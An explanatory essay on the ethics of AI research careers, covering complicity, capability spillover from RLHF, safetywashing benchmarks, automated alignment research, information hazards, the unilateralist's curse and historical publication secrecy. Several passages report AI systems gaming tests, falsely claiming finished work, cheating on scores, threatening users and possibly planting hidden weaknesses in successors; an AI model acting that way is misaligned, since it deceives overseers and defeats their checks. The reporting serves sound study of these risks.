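Suppose that on the day a researcher named Ines hands over her method, a rival company publishes the same one. Her decision has made almost no difference to anyone. If a disaster followed, people could still ask her why she had built it. "It would have happened anyway" would explain why she wasn't the reason they suffered, but not why she was willing to take part. In the same way, a getaway driver is still guilty even if the gang had another driver waiting.

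Philosophers call this kind of responsibility complicity. It depends on what a person knew, how directly she helped and whether she wanted the result. An engineer who trained the model knowing of the danger is more complicit than one who ordered the chips. Making no difference does lessen a person's blame somewhat, since we would think worse of Ines if only she could have supplied the method.

Williams thought the utilitarian answer was wrong for George, and not only because taking the job would make him complicit. He rejected what he called negative responsibility, the idea that I am just as responsible for what I fail to prevent as for what I do. On that view, George's opposition to chemical weapons is one more preference to count, and his rival's enthusiasm can outweigh it. But George has built part of his life around that opposition. Demanding that he drop it because of what somebody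 else plans to do is, in Williams's phrase, "an attack on his integrity". By integrity Williams meant acting from one's own deepest commitments, which is different from keeping one's hands clean.

Williams didn't think integrity always takes priority. In his companion example, a traveller called Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty innocent people. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot one himself. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably, but not obviously, right that Jim should do it. But he insisted that if Jim refused, the soldiers would be the ones who killed the prisoners. If the captain then told Jim that the refusal left him with no alternative, "he would have been lying, like most who use that phrase". The same criticism may apply to AI executives who say that their competitors leave them no choice.

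Glover was less impressed by integrity. He named the opposing view after Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave man may have to let the lie into the world but need not bring it in himself. Glover replied that other people usually suffer when we keep our own hands clean. He retold Dostoevsky's story of a wicked old woman in a lake of fire whose only good deed was to give a beggar an onion. An angel starts to pull her out with the onion. When other sinners catch hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks.

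Glover suggested that part of the disagreement comes from confusing judgements of acts with judgements of people. We can admire someone's character and still think he chose wrongly. In Bernard Williams's example, Jim can save nineteen people by shooting one. If Jim said he couldn't bring himself to shoot, we would see a fine trait that had too strong a hold on him. If he cited Williams and said he was letting nineteen people die to preserve his integrity, we would think him self-absorbed.

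Most AI researchers are closer to George than to Jim. They can't point to a particular person they would save by taking the job, and the benefit of taking it depends on guesses about r, s and what their rivals would do next. When those guesses put the net benefit near zero, a researcher's unwillingness to build something she thinks may kill people is a good reason to refuse. A safety specialist with strong evidence that her presence prevents a great deal of harm is more like Jim, and her distaste for her employer should weigh less. She needs that evidence because it is comforting to believe that things would be worse without her.

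## Whether moving to safety research resolves the conflict

A researcher who fears her own work can move to safety research without giving up her career. Most of her skills carry over, because someone who can train a model to write better programs can usually train it to stop cheating on tests. But safety research often makes a model more useful, and a more useful model brings in money to build a stronger one.

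Suppose a researcher named Ines joins her company's safety team. She finds a way to halve the number of times a coding model claims to have finished work that it hasn't done. The model now misleads fewer people. Customers also trust it with longer jobs and pay more for it, and the company spends the extra money on computing power.

Capability spillover is a gain in AI capabilities that results from work meant to make AI systems safe. Ines's fix causes some directly, since a model that detects an unfinished job is more likely to finish it. The indirect effect through sales and investment may be larger and is much harder to measure.

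A standard that allowed no spillover would rule out most safety research on real models. In 2002 Nick Bostrom proposed a less strict one, differential technological development, which means advancing protective technology ahead of dangerous technology. Suppose AI will become dangerous in 80 weeks and researchers need 100 weeks to learn how to control it, which leaves a dangerous gap of 20 weeks. A project that brings control forward by three weeks and dangerous AI forward by one cuts the gap to 18 weeks. If it instead brings control forward by one week and dangerous AI forward by three, the gap grows to 22 weeks, even though the project has produced genuine safety research.

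### From robot clips to ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known example of safety research with a large commercial effect. In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers write a formula that scores a system's behaviour, and the system learns to raise its score, sometimes in ways the programmers did not intend. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues replaced the formula with people's choices between examples of the system's behaviour. The team worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and included Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.

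For a chatbot, the method works roughly like this:

1. A model that has learned from a large amount of text writes two answers, A and B, to the same request.
2. A person picks the better answer.
3. A second model, the reward model, studies thousands of these choices and learns to give every answer a score. If A scores r_A and B scores r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)). A lead of one point means a 73% chance.
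4. The first model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In the 2017 experiments, people compared short clips of AI systems playing Atari games or controlling simulated robots. They gave feedback on less than 1% of what the systems did, and about an hour of a person's time was enough to teach a complicated new behaviour.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Paul Christiano defended research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and explained why he had counted it as safety research. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people judge a model's actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it to act in ways they rated highly. Before 2017, most of the researchers he spoke to thought human judgment was too expensive for this. He wanted to show that a basic version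 worked so that others would take up the harder problems, such as what to do when people can't tell whether an answer is good.

The method was also good for business. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of an RLHF-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. RLHF slightly lowered scores on some standard language tests, so a researcher who looked for spillover only in those tests would have found none. OpenAI used RLHF again for ChatGPT, which the bank UBS estimated had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

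### Did RLHF do more harm than good?

Christiano argued that RLHF mattered little to AI companies' profits at the time. He thought that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became valuable. His "wild" guess was that his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, including early work on language models, had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

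He also doubted that a delay would have helped much, because if companies had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then rushed to catch up. He preferred that training a transformative system cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, since a low starting point leaves room for faster growth later. One reader replied that the delay would still help if people then decided not to rush, but that would depend on agreements that didn't exist in 2023.

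Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought Christiano had badly underestimated the effect. In the comments on the post, he guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. He estimated that ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks, compared with Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks for its release.

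They also disagreed about whether others would have developed RLHF soon. Habryka pointed out that Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab that had set it up, and many of its staff came from OpenAI. But DeepMind had described a chatbot trained with RLHF, Sparrow, two months before ChatGPT appeared. Sparrow is poor evidence that others would have developed RLHF without the safety researchers, because Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the Sparrow paper, had earlier started OpenAI's team for applying RLHF to language models.

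Christiano's best evidence was a comparison of two OpenAI models, one trained on answers that people wrote or rated highly and the other trained with RLHF. He saw only modest differences between them, though their training data may also have differed, which makes the comparison less reliable. Habryka's best evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened some of its users in February 2023. Outsiders had guessed that Microsoft built it without RLHF, and Habryka argued that, if they were right, Bing showed how unsellable a chatbot without RLHF would be. Another reader thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

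Both observations could be right. As one participant suggested, RLHF may improve ordinary answers only slightly and still prevent many of the terrible ones. A company can't easily sell a chatbot that is usually charming but occasionally threatens a customer, so preventing terrible answers may have been RLHF's largest contribution to both safety and sales.

Another critic argued that RLHF was harmless only if others would have developed it anyway. Christiano rightly answered that any spillover should be weighed against the benefits. He had hoped to build quickly on RLHF with more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, but these needed models roughly 100 times larger than he had expected. He therefore conceded that safety researchers could have left RLHF to others and worked on something else in the meantime, which weakens the case for its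 benefits.

If Christiano's estimate of a few days is right, RLHF needed to advance safety research by only slightly more than that to be worthwhile, and it probably did. The benefits would have to be much larger if Habryka's estimate of weeks is right, and the follow-up work that was supposed to provide them started late. Neither of them could measure the effect, so the case for RLHF remains plausible but unproven.

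### When a safety score measures capability

A company can also present ordinary capability gains as safety progress. For example, it might train a bigger model that does better on a safety test, then announce that it has made AI safer. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses that word for the practice and checks which safety benchmarks make it possible.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge. The score was the first principal component, the weighted sum of results that varied most between models, and it captured about 71% of the variation between them. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated and −100% that one is the reverse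 of the other.

| Benchmark | What earns a high safety score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
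| Weapons proxy, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. Ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so MT-Bench, which rewards much the same thing as RLHF, tested capability about as well as they did. The weapons benchmark's correlation with capability is negative almost by definition, because models get higher safety scores on it for knowing less.

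The sycophancy result is more worrying, since stronger chat models pandered more. RLHF may contribute, because people like to hear that they are right, but it can't be the whole explanation. Ren and colleagues found nearly the same correlation (−65.6%) in models that hadn't yet had chat training.

The choice of formula can determine how closely a model's calibration score correlates with its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time on answers it gives 80% confidence. Ren and colleagues measured calibration in two ways. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, because its formula also gives better scores to models that get more answers right. A measure that leaves this out had a correlation of only 20.1%.

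A high correlation doesn't show that the safety work behind a score was worthless. Richer countries tend to have fewer deaths per car, but seat belts still save lives in all of them. A comparison of 26 models can't show how a safety method affects any one model. To measure that effect, researchers have to train the same model with and without the method.

Differences in companies' budgets could also produce the correlation. Companies that buy the most computing power can usually also afford the most safety training, so their models might do well on both capability and safety tests even if the safety scores came entirely from the safety training. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that will persist as models grow. This is good advice for choosing a topic, but a problem that scaling will solve in three years can still hurt people in the meantime.

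Later studies have found no stable relationship between safety and capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to take dangerous actions, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and general quality. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review, cites preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that safety training reduced vulnerability substantially more than scaling alone would predict, which is some evidence that safety researchers contribute something that bigger models would not provide.

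*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small sample of models can mislead. In tests of whether models in fictional scenarios would blackmail people or leak secrets, more capable models behaved worse, but the correlation shrank from −0.44 with 21 models to −0.16 with 40. On another benchmark, in which models judge whether an agent's past actions were unsafe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of 21 real models on the main score. Any single correlation cited to prove that safety and capability go together, or that they conflict, therefore depends on the choice of models and scoring rule.

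### Fewer failures, worse failures

Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have said that safety and capability need not conflict. According to Nolan, they argue that more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. This is plausible, because a model has to understand a request before it can carry it out. If safety required nothing more than following users' intentions, a worried researcher could stay in capabilities research with a clear conscience.

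But when a more powerful model departs from its user's intentions, the consequences can be more severe. Suppose a weaker model goes wrong once in 1,000 tasks and causes $100 of damage each time, while a stronger one goes wrong once in 10,000 tasks and causes $10,000 of damage. The stronger model is ten times as reliable, yet its expected damage is $1 per task, compared with 10 cents for the weaker one. The difference in total damage would be even bigger if people gave the stronger model more work and checked it less often.

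How often a model misbehaves also depends on what people ask it to do. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites the companies' own results on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. People rarely give a model an impossible task on purpose, but they may well do so by accident when they hand it work they don't understand themselves.

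Following instructions also doesn't make a model safe, since a model that understands a criminal's intentions perfectly is more dangerous than one that misunderstands them. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that researchers still have no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". The executives may be right about how models behave on average, but rare failures matter most for catastrophic risk.

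### AI systems that do safety research

Two studies from 2026 suggest that capable models could speed up safety research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents a problem in which a weak model has to teach a strong one, as a stand-in for people supervising machines smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it possibly could. Jan Leike, who had also worked on the 2017 paper about human feedback, was one of the researchers.

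According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers scored 0.23 after seven days of refining existing methods. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, for about $18,000, and scored 0.97. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics problems it had not been designed for, but only 0.47 on coding. When Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Some agents also tried to game the score, including one that found the most common answer was usually right and had the student model ignore its teacher.

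Four months later, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported an experiment in which AI agents tried to fix ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, read the score and tried again. The best methods reduced all ten faults and mostly kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger.

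The team also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after about six hours on average. For deception, it closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human researchers, according to Anthropic. But the humans had one attempt and saw no results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. They also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually an agent resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

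Their most interesting test used a slightly weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and raised its score to 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults. The version that Anthropic released, after its full alignment training, scored 72%. Both studies come from a company that would benefit if its models turned out to be good at safety research, though both report their failures in detail.

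Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, doubt that this success will carry over to the problems that matter most. Those problems have no clear score, and people often misjudge the answers. Nobody can safely release a powerful AI system to see whether it turns against its makers, so researchers have to infer its behaviour from tests on weaker systems or in artificial settings. If an AI that does research learns to produce work people approve of, its remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones people don't notice.

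They also warn against adding up evidence that shares the same flaw. Suppose five safety checks each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the checks are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. If copies of one AI system designed all five and made the same mistake in each, the chance could be as high as 20%. A company might then release the model believing it was hundreds of times safer than it was.

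Capabilities research has fewer of these problems, because a company can train a model, measure whether it writes better programs and try again. An AI system that can do both kinds of research may therefore speed up capabilities more than safety. Chen and colleagues raise the similar concern that harder faults may appear only when a model works for days, so each safety experiment would take longer while feedback on capabilities stayed quick.

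This evidence gives a company a reason to use its present models for safety research, but little reason to hurry towards stronger ones. The agents in both studies ran on models that already existed. Sonnet 5's results even suggest that a company could pause at its current level and still have useful AI help with the next model. Safety would require stronger models if the remaining problems were too hard for both people and present models. That may be true, but neither study tested it. Even then, a stronger assistant would help only if researchers could check its work.

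In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Yoshua Bengio called plans to speed up AI research with the most advanced AI systems "crazy dangerous", because a deceptive system might build hidden weaknesses into its successor. He would leave this research to systems like his Scientist AI. He argued that such a system could also guard other models without having goals, because it would only have to predict whether an action would cause harm. But a system that predicts the effects of actions very well would also be useful for choosing them, and someone could connect it to a program that has goals. Bengio himself said that very intelligent machines could be dangerous in the wrong hands even if people kept control of them. His own safety research could therefore also do a lot to advance the capabilities that worry him.

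### Three questions for a safety project

Before Ines starts a project, she can ask what it would add to safety and to capability, and who would use it. Rough answers are enough to tell some projects apart. Suppose she is choosing between her method for reducing how often models falsely claim to have finished a task and a test for whether a model behaves worse when given signs that nobody is watching.

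To judge what each adds to safety, she should name the failure it addresses and ask whether others would fix that failure without her. Customers complain about unfinished work, so the product team will probably fix it eventually. A model that hides its bad behaviour may draw no complaints, which makes the test for it more valuable. That test is also more likely to stay useful for stronger models, though a clever enough model might recognise it.

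Ines could measure the effect on capability by training the same model with and without her method and comparing the results on ordinary tasks. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made models significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Someone worried about spillover should look just as carefully for improvements. She should also ask how much more customers would pay or how much longer they would let the model work alone, because the 2022 language tests did not measure most of what made RLHF valuable. The method for reducing false claims would probably have a large effect on these. The test would have a small effect unless the company used its results to train a more dependable product.

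The third question can change the answers to the other two. An outside inspector might use the test to delay a release, while a product team might use it to approve one sooner. Publishing it would let rivals use it for either purpose. Ines can ask her managers in advance which result would make them hold a model back. If they can't name one, researchers may still learn something from the test, but she shouldn't count on it to make the company's next release safer.

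## Whether to publish research that may be dangerous

AI researchers usually publish what they find, and many also give away their code and trained models. Bengio has admitted that he never questioned this openness before he began to worry about AI. Publishing lets other people repeat an experiment and find its mistakes, and it earns the author credit for the idea. It also lets students, universities and small companies learn methods they couldn't have afforded to develop, which matters a great deal in a field where industry makes about nine in ten notable models.

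Openness can also protect people. A bank that knows how well software can imitate a voice can stop accepting voices as proof of identity. And if laboratories publish their work, outsiders can see what they are doing and object to it.

The argument against publishing is that some true information is dangerous. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. A false belief that a medicine is safe can also kill people, but the remedy for that is more information.

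Bostrom described several kinds of hazard. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a skilled person can develop without the details, and sometimes just learning that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard comes from pointing to something already public that a malicious person might have overlooked.

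Suppose Ines, the hypothetical researcher with the efficient training method, publishes a single graph showing that her model needed a third of the usual computing power. She has revealed almost no data, but every rival now knows that searching for such a method is worth several months of work.

Hiding information can also backfire. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. He also argued that a country with a large military lead may be wise not to invent the next weapon early, because its rivals will eventually steal or copy the design. A researcher who expects her results to leak has the same reason to think about the danger before she starts the project.

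### Attackers, defenders and patches

Whether publishing a dangerous result helps or harms depends on who can use it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) offer a way to compare how much publication helps people who want to misuse the research with how much it helps people who want to stop them.

Publication helps attackers only if they wouldn't have got the knowledge otherwise and can use it. A government with its own AI laboratory may not need the paper, and an ordinary criminal may not understand it. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to apply the method but not to invent it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone".

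Defenders gain if the paper tells them something new, if more of them then work on a solution, and if a solution exists that people can afford to adopt. Computer security usually meets these conditions. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program can warn its maker, who writes a fix within weeks and sends it to users over the internet. Criminals might well have found the flaw themselves. So it often makes sense to publish the flaw once the maker has had time to respond.

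Other fields have nothing like a software patch. In 2003 a computer scientist published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. Locksmiths were furious, because the only complete remedy was to replace the locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Publishing centrifuge designs in the 1960s would have helped countries make nuclear weapons, but it wouldn't have helped anyone defend against them.

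Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse will often be hard to patch because it exploits ordinary social habits. They describe criminals who used artificial speech to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. People recognise one another by voice, and no software update can change that. A program that detects fake voices might help, but it would sometimes flag real people, and the phone company would have to monitor calls. Attackers can also train their systems to fool the detector.

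They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases. This conclusion doesn't count the other benefits of science, such as economic growth, so a paper could be bad for security and still worth publishing. They deal mainly with deliberate misuse, but suggest that the same reasoning applies to careless use.

That extension matters for catastrophic risk because the people most able to use Ines's method are rival companies with no wish to hurt anybody. They are in the Goldilocks zone if they could apply the method tomorrow but would need six months to find it themselves. The method adds little to defense, since a cheaper way to train a model does little to show anyone how to control it. University safety researchers could afford to study somewhat larger models, but this benefit seems small compared with the help to companies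 that already have the computers.

Ines may answer that a rival will soon publish the method anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe would have her ignore this and ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That question is good for choosing a rule for everyone, but it is less helpful to a researcher who knows that the rest of the field won't follow the rule. Withholding her paper would then only delay the method's release until someone else published it, though a delay of six months may still be worthwhile.

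Ines could also publish only part of the work. An explanation of the idea mostly helps experts who could write the code themselves. The code helps people with less skill, and a trained model helps those who can't pay to train one. If she fears what frontier companies will do, withholding the code won't help much, because they only need a clear description.

### One optimist is enough

Suppose five researchers have each discovered the same method, and each wants only what is best for the world. The true value of publishing it is −1, where 0 is neutral, but none of them knows this. Each estimates the value with a normally distributed random error that has a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if the estimate is above 0.

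A single researcher publishes only if her error is greater than +1, which has a probability of 16%. If each of N researchers publishes with probability p, the probability that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For five researchers, that is 58%, and for ten it is 82%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Nobody in the example is selfish or biased, and the average of the ten estimates would probably be close to the truth. But the most optimistic person makes the decision, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who has most overestimated what the item is worth.

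The figures apply only if the researchers make independent mistakes. If all ten had read the same misleading paper and made the same error, the chance would stay at 16%. Real researchers' mistakes fall somewhere in between.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies, one of which is for the researchers to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. But they may not know who else has the method, and asking strangers whether to publish it would mean describing it to them, which creates the hazard the researchers are worried about.

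Each researcher could instead demand a higher estimate before publishing. She should ask what the paper is probably worth if her estimate turns out to be the highest. In a model where a paper's true value is as likely to be positive as negative, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold is 0.54 for two researchers and 1 for four. The table shows the effect of raising the threshold from 0 to 1.

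| Researchers able to publish | Chance a harmful paper (−1) appears, threshold 0 | Chance a harmful paper (−1) appears, threshold 1 | Chance a useful paper (+1) appears, threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 50% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 97% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% | over 99% |

A lone researcher who used the higher threshold would suppress half of these useful papers. A group of five or ten would lose very few, because at least one of them would almost certainly think a useful paper was worth publishing.

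The third remedy is to let the group decide, through law, custom or a vote. If the five took a majority vote, they would release the harmful paper only about 3% of the time. The researchers needn't change their minds to accept the result, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Where a vote is impossible, each researcher could publish only if she thinks a majority would have agreed.

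An obvious objection is the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most of the officials with access to the papers presumably thought he shouldn't leak them, so an imaginary vote among those officials would have kept him quiet. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case themselves and admit that lone dissenters may have done more good than harm throughout history. But they reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the public might have voted for the leak even though the officials would not have.

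*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, takes the objection further, arguing that people who defy a group already risk losing friends, funding and promotion, so a rule telling them to defer adds to a pressure that is strong enough. One reader added that if nine people in ten take their opinion from the same guru, their agreement is worth little more than the guru's opinion. Fifty employees of one AI company who have heard the same talks are in a similar position.

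Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, suggests a sensible limit to the rule. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on despite signs of side effects, since years of trials will follow and somebody else will catch the problem. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where society has no such protection, as with small chances of enormous harm, weak regulation or new technology. He gives future AI as an example of all three.

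What the dissenter wants to release also matters. Ellsberg's documents let the public judge its government, while Ines's method would let companies build stronger models sooner. Deferring to colleagues seems a good rule when others could use a method to do harm, but a bad one when the dissenter has evidence that those colleagues are doing harm.

### The physicists of 1939 and 1940

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, began worrying about nuclear weapons in 1933, when he realised that one nuclear reaction might set off others in a chain. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with one another. He predicted that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". British physicists responded with little enthusiasm, partly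 because they thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Weart used letters and interviews to reconstruct what happened next.

In January 1939 Szilard learned that German scientists had split the uranium atom. If a splitting atom released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split other atoms, and a bomb might be possible. Enrico Fermi answered "Nuts!" when Szilard told him that the work should stay secret.

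On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was also studying whether splitting uranium released neutrons. He later recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he had told Joliot nobody should publish if it did. His letter was much vaguer. He wrote that physicists in New York were discussing whether to hold results back, and that he would send a cable if they decided anything. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, so in March the French team announced that splitting uranium did release neutrons.

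Szilard's and Fermi's groups at Columbia University had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the journal *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then argued for delaying publication. Fermi hated the idea but said he would accept the majority's wish, and he asked the journal to wait. When he saw the French paper, he thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the crucial figure, the number of neutrons released by each split atom.

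On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, which would prove who had been first, but the journals wouldn't print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington agreed to help, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

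Joliot's team cabled back that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, and then that they would publish. They decided this partly because Joliot believed in open, international science. A pact that seemed to come from two refugees without much standing also looked unlikely to hold, and if others broke it, the French would lose the credit and perhaps the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They doubted that privately circulated papers would stay out of Germany, and an American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group had already made the French team's discovery. Joliot later wrote to Szilard that he accepted an agreement in principle, but that it would have to include every laboratory able to do the work.

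Szilard's side gave in and published too. On 22 April the French reported that each split atom released between three and four neutrons, though the true figure is about 2.5. Their paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany soon wrote to their governments about it. Weart thinks the plan had very nearly succeeded.

Scientists adopted secrecy gradually over the next year. After war broke out in September, those in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing such work, but Americans kept publishing it. In February 1940 Szilard finished a paper on how to build a reactor and asked *Physical Review* not to print it. He persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. He also asked Fermi to keep quiet about how few neutrons carbon absorbs, which made it suitable for a reactor.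 Fermi lost his temper, but he agreed when George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, made the same request.

That May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could make a new element that would split as uranium does. The element was plutonium, which was later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publishing the paper. But on 15 June, two physicists at Berkeley who hadn't seen the connection with bombs published the first step of the same process.

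Protests from as far away as Britain helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, win support for a voluntary system. Journal editors sent papers on uranium to his committee, which cleared the harmless ones and shared the others with a small group. Breit promised authors that their work would eventually be published with its original date. Within weeks, American papers on the subject appeared only if the committee approved them, and the government had played no part in the system. *Physical Review* published the withheld papers in 1946, according to APS News (2024).

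Weart suggests that the silence about carbon may have affected the war. In 1940 German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and they turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Some later historians think the Germans knew purer carbon might work but rejected it as too expensive. Openness is best at correcting mistakes, and if Weart is right, the silence helped because it kept the Germans from correcting theirs.

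Fermi and Joliot were partly right that the secret was out. Newspapers had written about uranium bombs, and *Nuclear Fission* (1986) describes the possibility as common knowledge, although few people had thought deeply about what it meant. But the useful details were still unknown, and Breit's committee kept some of them secret for years. An AI researcher who says "everybody knows" a dangerous idea should check whether everybody also knows how to make it work.

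The physicists had advantages that AI researchers lack. By June 1940 Germany was defeating France, and the Americans agreed that they wanted to keep their results from the Germans. Most of the country's important physics papers also passed through one editor's office. AI researchers can post a paper online in an afternoon, and the people a worried researcher most wants to keep it from may be her former classmates.

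### GPT-2, the model OpenAI wouldn't release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. So it published a paper and a small version with 124 million parameters, but withheld the full version, which had about 1.5 billion.

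OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, while it watched for misuse and let outside partners study the system. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim as buying time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) reported that most academics in the field had reacted badly the day after OpenAI announced GPT-2. Some said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was holding it back to attract publicity. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, thought such models weren't dangerous. When his team released one that September, he said that they were dangerous, and that this was a reason to make them available to people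 working on defences. Both positions supported release, which suggests that he didn't base the policy on the danger.

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, tried to show that withholding the full model was futile. They built a version of it from OpenAI's description, using about $50,000 of free cloud computing, and released it in August. Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them. But that month gives a software company time to write a patch, and no company could write one that stops the public from believing well-written lies.

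Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also announced a copy of GPT-2 and planned to release it. After talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, he decided not to, mainly because he thought a norm of caution would matter more for later models. Leahy and the Brown students could each release a copy but disagreed about whether to, so the more optimistic side determined the outcome, as in Bostrom's model. A year later Leahy helped found EleutherAI, a group that set out to make an open copy of GPT-3.

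When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat and that determined people could copy a model without its help. The full model added very little to the version released in August. Readers in a Cornell University study had rated its text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the August version.

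The quiet outcome suggests that GPT-2 itself wasn't very dangerous, and critics took it as proof that OpenAI had exaggerated. But the decision should be judged by what OpenAI knew in February, when nobody had tested how people would use such a model, and a nine-month delay was a small sacrifice. If researchers mock every precaution that turns out to be unnecessary, the next team will be slower to take one. However, if a company warns about a model that turns out to be harmless, people may not listen to its next warning.

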